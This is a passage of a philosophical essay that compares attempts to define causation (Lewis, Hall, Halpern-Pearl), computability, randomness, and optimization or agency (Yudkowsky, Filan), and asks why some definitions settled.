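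Using chains also makes the definition count too many events as causes. Chains can be joined end to end, so on this definition a cause of a cause of e is always a cause of e. In an example from Hartry Field, someone leaves a bomb outside a man's door, and the man finds it, puts out the fuse and survives. The bomb caused him to put out the fuse, and putting out the fuse caused him to survive, so the bomb counts as a cause of his survival. Lewis accepted this, arguing that historians trace chains of events in the same way and conclude that the first event caused the last. Historians do reason this way, but few would count a failed assassination as a cause of the target's survival.

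### Causation as influence

One response to late preemption is that, without Suzy's throw, a different shattering would have happened slightly later. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, replied that people do not normally distinguish events so finely. For example, he had recently postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that same event to take place. Treating the later shattering as a different event also makes too many things causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of his death.

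In 1986 Lewis had tried another repair, proposing that a process is causal if it is intrinsically like one in which the effect depends on the cause. Suzy's rock flies just as it would if Billy were absent, and in that situation the shattering does depend on her throw, so her throw counts as a cause. Lewis later gave five reasons for abandoning this idea, including a kind of case that Jonathan Schaffer had discovered, called trumping. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major's order. But perhaps nothing interrupts the process that begins with the sergeant's shout. That process would then be just like one in which he shouts alone, and Lewis's repair would count the sergeant's order as a cause too.

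Lewis's new theory, first published in 2000, replaced dependence with influence. An event c influences e if there is a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of c, namely c₁, c₂ and so on, and a range of alterations of e, at least some of them different, such that

if c₁ had occurred, e₁ would have occurred; if c₂ had occurred, e₂ would have occurred; and so on

On this theory, causation is a chain of influence. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. The theory also handles trumping, since the soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", whatever the sergeant shouted.

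Lewis's account depends heavily on which alterations count as too distant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), revised in 2024, points out that Billy's throw would have affected the shattering if he had thrown before Suzy. Lewis has to exclude that alteration while allowing similar ones to Suzy's throw, and he gave no measure of distance. Simon Keller raised the reverse problem, a cause whose alteration would have made no difference. In his example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Retreat!" to soldiers who know that the sergeant is better placed to spot danger. The soldiers retreat because the sergeant's order alarms them. If he had given any other order, they would have felt no alarm and retreated anyway, in obedience to the major. Lewis answered that we may hold fixed their thought that this is a time to obey the sergeant, even though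 a different order would not have given them that thought. Defenders of safety have the same kind of freedom when they decide which worlds are nearby.

The theory still counts too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The theory counts the rain as a cause of the fire because the rain influences when and how the forest burns, but most people would say that it caused only the delay. Lewis was willing to accept delaying events as causes. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that influencing an event and causing it are different relations, and the rain example is a good reason to agree with him.

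### One relation or two?

Ned Hall suspected that no single definition could work. In one of his examples, Billy is flying escort for a bomber and shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot the bomber down. The bombing succeeds, and it would not have succeeded without Billy. He contributes by preventing something that would have prevented the bombing. Hall argued in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) that cases of this kind bring several attractive principles into conflict:

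- Dependence: if e would not have happened without a distinct event c, then c is a cause of e.
- Locality: an unbroken chain of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what else is happening around it.
- Transitivity: a cause of a cause of e is a cause of e.

By the first principle, Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing. But no chain of events runs from the dogfight to the bomber, so locality fails. Suppose that the enemy base was about to recall the fighter by radio. Billy, the fighter and the bomber could all do exactly what they did before, but the bombing would no longer depend on Billy's shot. So whether his shot is a cause depends on something outside the process, and intrinsicness fails. Field's bomb shows the problem with combining dependence and transitivity.

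Hall concluded that people use the word "cause" for two relations. One is dependence, which satisfies only the first principle. The other is production, which satisfies the remaining three. One event produces another when it brings it about through a connecting process. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on her throw because Billy's rock is close behind. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot does not produce it. In most everyday cases both relations hold, so people rarely need to distinguish them.

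Lewis instead kept dependence and transitivity and gave up the other two principles. He noted that double prevention turns out to be very common, and that intrinsicness would fail in a world where God was a third party to every causal connection. One can therefore keep a single concept of causation if one accepts that the bomb helped its target to survive. Hall's proposal avoids that result but still requires a definition of production.

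Philosophers could also try to settle the dispute about Henry and the fake barns by distinguishing two senses of knowledge, so that he knows in one sense but not in the other. They would need a reason for the distinction besides the dispute itself. Hall had such a reason for splitting causation into dependence and production, because each can occur without the other and each obeys principles that people find plausible on their own.

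### Causes in equations

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition that uses structural equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. To find out what would happen if someone intervened on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations alone. For late preemption, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, let SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the bottle, and let BS be 1 if it shatters. Both children throw, and the remaining equations are

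SH = ST
BH = BT and not SH
BS = SH or BH

Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't, because hers arrives first. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest version of the definition. Let X be a variable, or a set of variables, with the actual value x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if

1. X = x, and the outcome occurs;
2. there is some set of other variables such that, if we hold them at their actual values and give X some different value, the outcome does not occur; and
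3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause. The second condition is the but-for test with some other variables held fixed, and the table shows how it works.

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
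| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw, the bottle shatters no matter which other actual facts we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

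The answer depends on the variables in the model. If we leave out SH and BH, the only equation is BS = ST or BT, in which the two throws play the same role, and Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Christopher Hitchcock that a model should include enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation. That is sensible advice for modellers, but the essential structure is presumably the causal structure, so someone who wants to define causation in other terms can't rely on this proposal.

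### From 2001 to 2015

The 2001 version allowed other variables to take non-actual values. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, one could suppose that Billy had not thrown, since the shattering would then depend on her throw. To exclude Billy's throw, a further clause required that the outcome still occur with the cause in place and the imagined changes made, even when any of the remaining variables were returned to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test. To make the shattering depend on it, we have to suppose that Suzy does not throw. If we then return BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws.

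In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The equation is

D = (A and B) or C, with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1

If B had shot and C had not, the death would have depended on A loading B's gun. So under the 2001 definition, A's loading was a cause of the death, even though B never fired. The 2005 version required the outcome to occur even when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we remove C's shot and B still doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives although A loaded the gun, so A's loading is not a cause.

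More counterexamples followed. Jonathan Livengood considered an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. On the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the result, but they become causes if we add a third candidate who gets no votes. This is because eight of the winner's supporters might have switched to the third candidate, leaving the votes at 9, 2 and 8. If one of the loser's supporters had then switched to the third candidate too, the top two would have tied.

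In another counterexample, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the man to survive. The 2005 definition makes it a cause, because his survival would have depended on it if the coffee had been poisoned.

Halpern had dealt with many such cases by adding variables or by considering only sufficiently normal situations. In 2015 he instead prohibited setting other variables to values they did not actually have. This excludes scenarios with poison that was never there or votes that nobody switched. It also makes the definition shorter, whereas most repairs to definitions of knowledge made them longer.

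But the change has a drawback. Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it. Under the earlier versions, each is a cause of the fire, but under the 2015 version only the two together are. Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause", and notes that the new version at least distinguishes this fire from one that needed both the match and the lightning.

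He could not easily have kept both verdicts, because the antidote and the forest fire have the same equation:

survival = antidote or no poison
fire = lightning or match

In both cases, the two conditions on the right are actually met. Any definition based only on the equations and the actual values must therefore classify the antidote and the lightning the same way. Anyone who thinks the lightning was a cause and the antidote was not has a counterexample to every such definition. This resembles Zagzebski's argument about knowledge, which also applies to all definitions of a certain form. Here too, we could avoid the conclusion in several ways. We could reject one of the verdicts, and Lewis thought people have no clear opinion about cases like the forest fire. We could also add variables until the equations differ, or base the definition on more information than the equations contain.

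In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that there must be more to causality than structural equations. In the version he later developed with Hitchcock, an imagined situation can establish causation only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. A world with poison and no antidote does not meet this standard, so the bodyguard is not a cause. But "normal" can mean either usual or morally or legally proper, and the two meanings may give different answers.

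Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, shows how this can go wrong, using definitions by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther that include a similar condition. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The supervisor's intention violates a moral norm, so these definitions allow us to set it aside and count the trainee's shot as a cause of the death. In a second story with the same structure, a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. A norm requires the supervising surgeon's intention, so we cannot set it aside, and the definitions imply that the trainee did not cause the patient to survive. This is hard to believe, and it suggests that moral norms are the wrong thing to add.

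### Can a few examples test a definition?

In 2010, Clark Glymour and colleagues objected to how philosophers tested these definitions. They argued that intuitions about a few small examples cannot support a general definition, because those examples are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and larger examples raise new puzzles.

The numbers grow very quickly. Suppose an effect either happens or doesn't, and depends on n factors that are each present or absent. There are 2ⁿ combinations of factors, and a rule has to say for each one whether the effect happens, so the number of possible rules is

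2^(2ⁿ)

With two factors there are 16 rules, with three there are 256, and with five there are about 4.3 billion. Many differ only in how we label the factors, but even without these duplicates there are far more than anyone could consider.

In one of their examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they go. They would have stayed if the first voter had chosen to stay, because the majority would then have decided. But if only the second voter had switched, the last four would have agreed, and the first voter's choice to go would still have won. On the 2015 definition, only the first person's vote is a cause. Halpern thinks the first two votes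 are both causes, and he gets that result by adding variables that record which part of the rule decided the outcome.

The objection is stronger against a claim to have found the right definition than against a claim to have refuted one. If we trust the verdict about the gun case, it refutes the 2001 definition however many other cases there are. But a definition that agrees with people about twenty stories could easily disagree with them about the next one, as the ranch vote suggests. There are also many complicated rules that nobody has any intuition about, and for those we may have to choose a verdict instead of discovering one.

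Definitions of knowledge have also been tested on small samples, but there is no way to count the cases comparable to the one structural equations provide for causation. With structural equations, a computer can list every small model and find those on which two definitions disagree. Some results also hold for models of every size. Halpern proved that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause on all three versions, and that anything that is part of a cause on the 2015 version is a cause on the other two. So we know where these definitions can disagree, which nobody has established for sensitivity, safety and the causal theory of knowledge. But the proofs do not establish which version is correct. Halpern wrote that he knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition is "right", and that the best one can do is to show that it is useful.

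### New definitions in 2025 and 2026

The cycle has continued, and according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), no one has yet found a universal mathematical definition of actual causation. Some researchers now prefer using several definitions to looking for one. Halpern's 2015 definition is still used, and *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies it to cases where a backup would have produced the effect if the actual cause had not. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the approach to the possible-worlds structures Lewis used, so people can ask about causes without first writing down equations, but this does not settle the disputed cases.

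*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) gives two definitions of primary cause for systems in which some quantities change continuously. One is based on actions and their effects, and the other on production. The paper uses a modified but-for test to justify the production definition. This support is a little more systematic than testing definitions on examples, but it covers only causes that bring about a result in a single sequence of actions.

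Beckers also found that some definitions are equivalent. Andreas and Günther had proposed seven definitions in seven papers and sorted the definitions into three rival types. To decide whether C caused E on a counterfactual account, we suppose that C did not happen and see whether E still follows. On what they call a factual account, we leave open whether C and E happen, then add C and see whether E follows. On a regularity account, C has to belong to a minimal set of actual conditions that is sufficient for E. Beckers proved that their latest definition, which is of the factual type, is equivalent to one of their regularity definitions and can be rewritten as a counterfactual definition that gives the same result in every model.

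The last proof relies on the fact that C either happens or doesn't. If some conditions guarantee E in both cases, they guarantee E on their own. So once we know that they guarantee E when C happens, it makes no difference whether we ask if they guarantee E when C is absent or when C is left open.

The three formulations converge in the sense that they are equivalent, but this gives the definition little support. They are not independent, because they use the same equations and the same condition about norms, and all of them fail on the story of the trainee surgeon. Beckers also found that Andreas and Günther had changed their explanation of why flipping a railway switch is not a cause of a train's arrival when both tracks lead to the station. They first attributed this to the structure of the case and later to norms, so their later definitions conflict with some of their earlier verdicts.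 If people revise the verdicts they use to test their definitions, a good match with the current verdicts is weak evidence.

### Interventions without a definition

While these disputes continued, the same equations became useful for working out what would happen if someone changed something. Researchers in fields such as epidemiology and econometrics mostly want answers of this kind, and they can often get them without deciding which events are actual causes. Glymour, who doubted that examples could settle the definition of actual causation, also helped develop methods for discovering causal structure from data.

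The barometer shows what the theory of interventions adds to ordinary statistics. Suppose that the pressure is low on 20 per cent of days. A storm follows on 80 per cent of those days and on 5 per cent of the others, and a working barometer reads low exactly when the pressure is low. Write do(low) for forcing the needle down by hand, which breaks its connection with the pressure. Then

P(storm | low) = 0.80
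P(storm | do(low)) = (0.20 × 0.80) + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.20

Seeing a low barometer reading is a good reason to expect a storm, but forcing the needle down leaves the chance of a storm at 20 per cent. We can test this figure by forcing the needle down on randomly chosen days and counting the storms. No experiment of this kind can show whether the lightning was a cause of the forest fire or only part of a cause, because people on both sides of that dispute accept the same equation and so expect the same result from every intervention.

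The theory of interventions does not define causation in other terms, because James Woodward and Hitchcock, two philosophers who developed it, explain an intervention partly by what the intervention causes. The theory resembles Williamson's account of knowledge, which also treats its main concept as basic, but it makes numerical predictions that can be false. Perhaps the nearest counterpart for knowledge is probability theory, which people use to decide how strongly their evidence supports a claim. A doctor can use probability theory to choose a treatment without deciding whether she knows the diagnosis. Similarly, an epidemiologist can estimate how many deaths a vaccine would prevent without a definition of "cause" that gives the right answer about Suzy and Billy.

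## Which definitions did settle, and why?

Halpern knew of no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is right. Mathematicians have come much closer to convincing arguments for definitions of two other informal ideas, computability and randomness. Early definitions of both had counterexamples, but mathematicians later found definitions of computability that nearly everyone accepts and a definition of randomness that many accept.

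### A function that was too fast

In the 1920s "computable" had no exact meaning. Mathematicians had in mind what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls an effective method. A person can carry out such a method with pencil and paper in a finite number of steps by following exact instructions that require no insight. Long multiplication is an example.

The primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, are only some of the computable functions. They are built from very simple operations, such as adding one, by combining operations and by repeating a step a number of times fixed in advance. Repeatedly adding one gives addition, repeated addition gives multiplication, and repeated multiplication gives powers.

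In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that is computable but not primitive recursive. A later, simpler version has three rules:

A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Anyone with enough paper can work out a value by applying the rules until only a number is left. But the values grow very quickly with m. A(1, 2) is 4, A(2, 2) is 7, A(3, 2) is 29, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. The following argument shows that no primitive recursive function grows as fast.

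1. For every primitive recursive function f, there is some fixed m such that f(n) is less than A(m, n) for every n. (This step takes some work to prove.)
2. Suppose that A(n, n) were primitive recursive. Then for some fixed m, A(n, n) would be less than A(m, n) for every n.
3. When n equals m, this means that A(m, m) is less than itself, which is impossible.

Adding Ackermann's function to the basic operations would not have solved the problem. Suppose someone defines the computable functions by a list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, which a person can write out by rote, and every function on the list gives an answer for every input. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is also computable, but it is not on the list, because it differs from each fₙ at n. Like Zagzebski's procedure, this one produces a counterexample to every definition of a certain form.

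### Why Gödel waited for Turing

The definitions that lasted avoid this problem because they include procedures that may never finish. If the nth procedure runs forever when given n, then g(n) has no value, and no procedure can identify all such cases in advance.

Kurt Gödel considered a definition of this kind in 1934, using a more general notion of recursion. The logician Alonzo Church (not the Church who wrote about Plantinga) proposed defining the computable functions as the recursive ones or as the lambda-definable ones, whose values can be found by a certain process of repeated substitution. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that these two definitions pick out the same functions. In 1936 Alan Turing proposed a third definition, based on an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules, and he proved that it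 agreed with the other two. Emil Post independently arrived at much the same analysis as Turing. Every later attempt at an exact definition has also turned out to be equivalent.

Gödel considered Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", according to a letter Church wrote in 1935. Gödel later said that he had not been convinced that even his own notion of recursion covered every case. He seems to have accepted the proposal only after he saw Turing's analysis, which he called correct "beyond any doubt".

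Turing started from what a human clerk does when calculating by rote. There is a limit to how many symbols she can distinguish, how many squares of paper she can see at once, and how many relevant states of mind she can be in. What she does next depends on her state of mind and the symbols she sees, and she can break the work into steps that each change at most one symbol. Turing showed that his machines can imitate any clerk who works this way. So if this description of the clerk is right, his machines can compute everything a clerk can.

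Turing's argument gives a reason to accept the definition, which the equivalence proofs alone do not. The logician Georg Kreisel asked of those proofs, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Several definitions could agree with one another and all miss the informal notion. Turing's argument also relies on intuition, as he admitted, but the intuitions concern the general limits on a clerk's work rather than strange cases. Gödel later questioned one of these limits, arguing that a mind keeps developing as it works. Turing described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

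The agreement covers only calculation by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that does each step in half the time of the one before, and so finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time. It could determine whether any given program ever finishes, which no Turing machine can do in general. This refutes the broad claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any conceivable machine can, but it isn't a counterexample to Turing's definition, because no clerk could work that way.

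### Random sequences

A fair coin is exactly as likely to land heads a hundred times in a row as to produce any other particular sequence of a hundred tosses. The probability of each is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Yet people who see a hundred heads suspect the coin. In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed a definition of a random sequence that would explain the difference for endless sequences. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a fair coin, his two conditions are

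1. the share of 1s approaches one half as the sequence goes on, and
2. the share still approaches one half in any endless selection of tosses, if the rule for selecting a toss uses only the results of earlier ones.

The sequence 010101... meets the first condition but not the second, because a rule that selects every other toss can pick out only 1s.

Von Mises had not said exactly what a selection rule is. If any rule at all is allowed, no sequence is random, since for each sequence some rule lists in advance exactly the places where the 1s happen to fall. Abraham Wald showed in the 1930s that random sequences do exist if the allowed rules can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing only the computable rules, which the new theory of computation had defined exactly.

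But Jean Ville had already shown in 1939 that every such list has a counterexample, a sequence that passes all the rules even though the 1s never outnumber the 0s at any point. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein's *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* gives a construction that is easy to follow with only a few rules. Suppose one rule selects every toss and another selects the even-numbered tosses.

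1. Sort the tosses by which rules select them. Here the odd-numbered tosses form one group and the even-numbered ones another.
2. Within each group, write 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.
3. The full sequence is 00110011... Both rules find equal shares of 0s and 1s in the long run.
4. Each 1 follows an earlier 0 in its own group, so the 1s can never be ahead.

If you keep tossing a fair coin, heads will eventually take the lead. The chance that heads has never been ahead is about 8 per cent after 100 tosses and 0.8 per cent after 10,000, and keeps falling towards zero. An infinite list of rules requires a more careful construction, but the result is the same. Church's definition therefore already had a counterexample when he published it.

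Ville proposed testing sequences with betting strategies instead. A gambler starts with some money, may stake any part of it on the next toss, and cannot borrow. If m(x) is her capital after the results x, a fair game requires

m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1)) / 2

where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 or a 1. She beats a sequence if her capital grows without limit. In Ville's kind of sequence, a 0 must come next whenever the two counts are level, so she can bet on it without risk. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, describe a single strategy that beats every sequence in which the 1s never lead. They also record that William Feller, reviewing Ville's work at the time, could see no reason to replace selection with betting. Von Mises's conditions may have been meant only to make sense of probability, in which case Ville's sequence shows that they do not fully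 define randomness but leaves their original purpose intact.

### Martin-Löf's definition

One could instead call a sequence random if it has every property that a fair coin's results have with probability one. But no sequence meets this definition, because a fair coin's results differ from any given sequence with probability one, and no sequence differs from itself. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf avoided this problem by considering only properties that an algorithm can test.

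A test of this kind picks out sequences with some regularity. For any small probability ε, an algorithm lists openings, or finite runs of first results, whose total probability is at most ε. A sequence fails the test if, for every ε, it begins with one of the openings listed for that ε. For example, a test for heads on every even-numbered toss can list the openings in which the first ten even-numbered tosses are all heads, which have a total probability of 1 in 1,024. For a smaller ε, it can list those in which the first twenty are all heads, and so on. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every such test.

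Martin-Löf also proved that a single test rejects every sequence that any of the others rejects. A newly discovered regularity that one of these tests can detect is therefore not a counterexample, because the definition already excludes sequences that have it. Critics can still object that the definition excludes too much, or that it should include more powerful tests.

Two other ideas lead to the same sequences. One is that a random sequence has no description much shorter than itself. Writing K again for the length of the shortest program with a given output, this means that for some constant c,

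K(first n results) ≥ n − c, for every n

*Equivalent characterizations of partial randomness for a recursively enumerable real* (2008) states the theorem that a sequence meets this condition if and only if it is Martin-Löf random. The other idea, due to Ville, is that no gambler can beat a random sequence. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved around 1970 that this idea is also equivalent to Martin-Löf's definition, given a suitable class of betting strategies.

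| Idea | A version that does not agree | The version that agrees |
|---|---|---|
| No detectable regularity | Every property with probability one (no sequence qualifies) | Properties an algorithm can test |
| No short description | Any programs (no sequence qualifies) | Programs that never begin with another complete program |
| No winning bet | Strategies an algorithm can compute (too many sequences qualify) | Strategies whose capital an algorithm can approximate from below |

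The agreement is impressive, but less so than for computability, because mathematicians reached it only by choosing the right version of each idea. Schnorr doubted one of these choices. He saw no good reason to allow strategies that an algorithm can approximate from below but not from above, and he thought Martin-Löf's definition excluded too many sequences. He proposed a broader definition, now called Schnorr randomness, which Bienvenu and Shen describe.

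Other notions remain in use, including Kurtz randomness, Demuth randomness and 2-randomness. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) calls Martin-Löf's definition central because it has many natural equivalents and fits intuition well. According to *Randomness* (2015), researchers on the foundations of the subject consider the problem solved. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness* (2014) disagrees, finding neither von Mises's approach nor Martin-Löf's satisfactory. But mathematicians can prove relationships between many of these notions. For example, every Martin-Löf random sequence is Schnorr random, but not the reverse.

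### What knowledge lacked

Different ideas led to the same definition of computability, and to a lesser extent of randomness. Two accounts of knowledge, safety and relevant alternatives, came close to this but were too vague for anyone to prove them equivalent. Beckers did prove some definitions of causation equivalent, but those definitions were not independent of each other.

Mathematicians also needed an exact definition of computability to answer an existing question. David Hilbert had asked for a method that would decide whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. Someone could have shown that such a method exists by presenting it, without a general definition. But Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, and to do that they had to say what all possible methods have in common. No comparable theorem depended on finding the right definition of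 knowledge.

This purpose also let mathematicians overrule ordinary judgements. Turing's definition counts a function as computable even if calculating one value would take longer than the age of the universe. That is an odd description of what a clerk can do, but it strengthens the impossibility result, which then rules out even methods that nobody could use in practice. The digits of π look random, but Martin-Löf's definition excludes them because a short program can print them. Nobody treats their appearance as a counterexample. The definition also doesn't determine whether a particular hundred tosses are random, because any finite sequence can be the start of a random one, yet that was the original puzzle. An epistemologist who gave up ordinary cases so easily would seem to be defining something other than knowledge.

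### Is agency like computation?

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares early computer science with agent foundations, the attempt to develop a mathematical theory of agents. Computation does not depend on what a computer is made of, and he argues that once people had a useful definition of it, they could make progress on important questions without further experiments. He thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have worked out the theory of computation if they had needed to. He hopes researchers can likewise work out a theory of agents from what they already know about them.

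Altair wrote that Turing developed the theory to build better computers. A commenter replied that Turing was trying to solve Hilbert's problem, which the title of his 1936 paper supports. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. The correction weakens the comparison because Turing had an exact question to answer, whereas Altair says that agent foundations researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

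Another commenter objected that computation might be "sort of a one-off" in being so easy to formalize. He cited Conor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, who had contrasted computation with metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy, and doubted that there is a correct way to do it. Leahy's remark was not about agency, so it supports only the point that some ideas may have no exact definition. The commenter also argued that people remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that did not.

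A third commenter answered by listing successes that began with thought or mathematics, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic replied that scientists had checked such theories against experiments. This is a good reply about Einstein, but proving the definitions of computability equivalent required no experiment. Experience matters more for deciding whether a definition is useful. *Paradigms for computation*, another post on the forum, argues that the classical theory of computation contained no specific errors but still became a poor guide to AI systems that learn.

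The list of successes doesn't show how often such projects succeed, because it leaves out the failures. Suppose 5 out of every 100 attempts to make an informal idea exact succeed, and people remember all 5 successes but only 5 of the 95 failures. Half of the attempts they remember will be successes, ten times the true rate. A list of famous failures would mislead in the opposite direction. It is also hard to know when to count an attempt as a failure. The attempt to define randomness would have looked like a failure in 1960, when von Mises's definition was 41 years old and Martin-Löf had not yet published his.

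Four cases are too few to show how often attempts at definition succeed. If we count computability and randomness as successes and knowledge and causation as failures, the rate is two out of four. Even if someone had picked these four at random, with no prior idea of the true rate, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 85 per cent. The four were not picked at random, since they are famous partly because of how they turned out.

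The successes show that an informal idea can have an exact definition that people accept, and that an early counterexample is no reason to give up. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, an unfinished post, points out that the abstract idea of computation had enough content for people to prove two definitions of it equivalent, and raises the question of what level of abstraction a theory of agency should work at. Researchers could try the same approach with agency by defining it in two ways that start from different ideas, then seeing whether they can prove that both definitions pick out the same systems.

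## How have definitions of optimization and agency fared?

Researchers have several definitions of optimization and agency that start from different ideas. The definitions cannot all be equivalent, because they classify even simple things differently, such as a bottle cap and a ball in a valley. Most of them appeared on LessWrong between 2008 and 2026, with readers' objections in the comments.

### Optimization in bits

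Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wanted to measure how small a target a mind can hit. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranked the possible outcomes by the mind's preferences and counted how many are at least as good as the actual one. If there are N possible outcomes, all weighted equally, and n of them are at least that good, then

optimization power = log₂(N / n) bits

Suppose someone wants to turn on as many of ten switches as possible, and gets nine on. There are 1,024 ways to set the switches. Ten of these have nine switches on and one has all ten on, so n is 11, and the optimization power is log₂(1,024 / 11), or about 6.5 bits. With all ten switches on, it would be 10 bits.

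The score depends on whose preferences we use. Any setting of the switches is the best one for someone who wanted exactly that setting, so even a setting picked by tossing coins scores 10 bits on some ranking. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself, and his answer was to treat something as an optimizer only if naming its goal and its power shortens our whole description of events and no better description avoids mentioning goals. For example, we can fully describe a coin that always lands heads without saying it has a goal.

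One reader objected that wealth and power also let people bring about unlikely outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a raw number of bits. Another reader pointed out that an unlikely outcome can be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits suggests that there isn't one, even though the chance of doing that well by luck is only 1 in 1,024. These objections limit what we can infer from the measure but don't refute it. A more serious difficulty, which Yudkowsky acknowledged, is that his condition about descriptions makes the answer depend on the observer. A mind that could model a human brain as a machine might never need to suppose that the person wants anything.

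### A bottle cap and a Go master

Someone inspecting an AI system may be in a similar position, because they have its code and can compute what it will do. In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, worried that developers might unknowingly train a neural network that itself searches for actions that score well on some measure. He wanted a definition that would let people detect such a search from the code, before running the system.

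He argued against a type of definition that does not mention an observer. Under a definition of this type, a system S optimizes a goal G if and only if G is achieved more fully than it would be if S did not exist or its parts were randomly rearranged. This condition resembles the but-for test for causation.

Filan's best-known counterexample, which he credits to Abram Demski, is a bottle cap. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with the cap on, so the cap meets the definition for the goal of keeping the water in. But the cap's designer, not the cap, did the optimizing. Filan did not find this example very compelling, because Yudkowsky's condition excludes the cap, which we can describe more simply as a rigid object of a certain shape. He therefore added his own liver, which has no such simple description. He would die without it and stop earning money, but his liver is not optimizing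 his bank balance.

Readers proposed repairs, which led to further counterexamples. One reader suggested that things like the cap are "downstream" of an optimizer, and used the same test to identify the optimizer's goal. Filan replied that natural selection would then be downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns, since without natural selection there would be no hotels. The reader added that the system must come causally after the optimizer. Another reader required an optimizer to sense the state of something, have at least two options, and choose between them in a way that tends to promote a goal. This excludes the cap, but the reader conceded that bubbles rising towards lower pressure might count, if we say they have the option of moving another way.

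Later, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan described an optimizer that does not meet the definition. He borrowed the idea from a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible, although she could not have done otherwise.

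In Filan's version, he is playing Go and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts to play very badly. Suppose Filan's side has a 70 per cent chance of winning if he plays and 95 per cent if Shin does. His side would do better without him, so on this definition he is not optimizing for a win, though he obviously is.

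This is a case of preemption, with Shin as the backup, and Halpern's treatment handles it too. If we hold fixed that Shin makes no moves and then remove Filan, nobody plays for his side and it loses. But this repair doesn't help with the cap, which has no backup.

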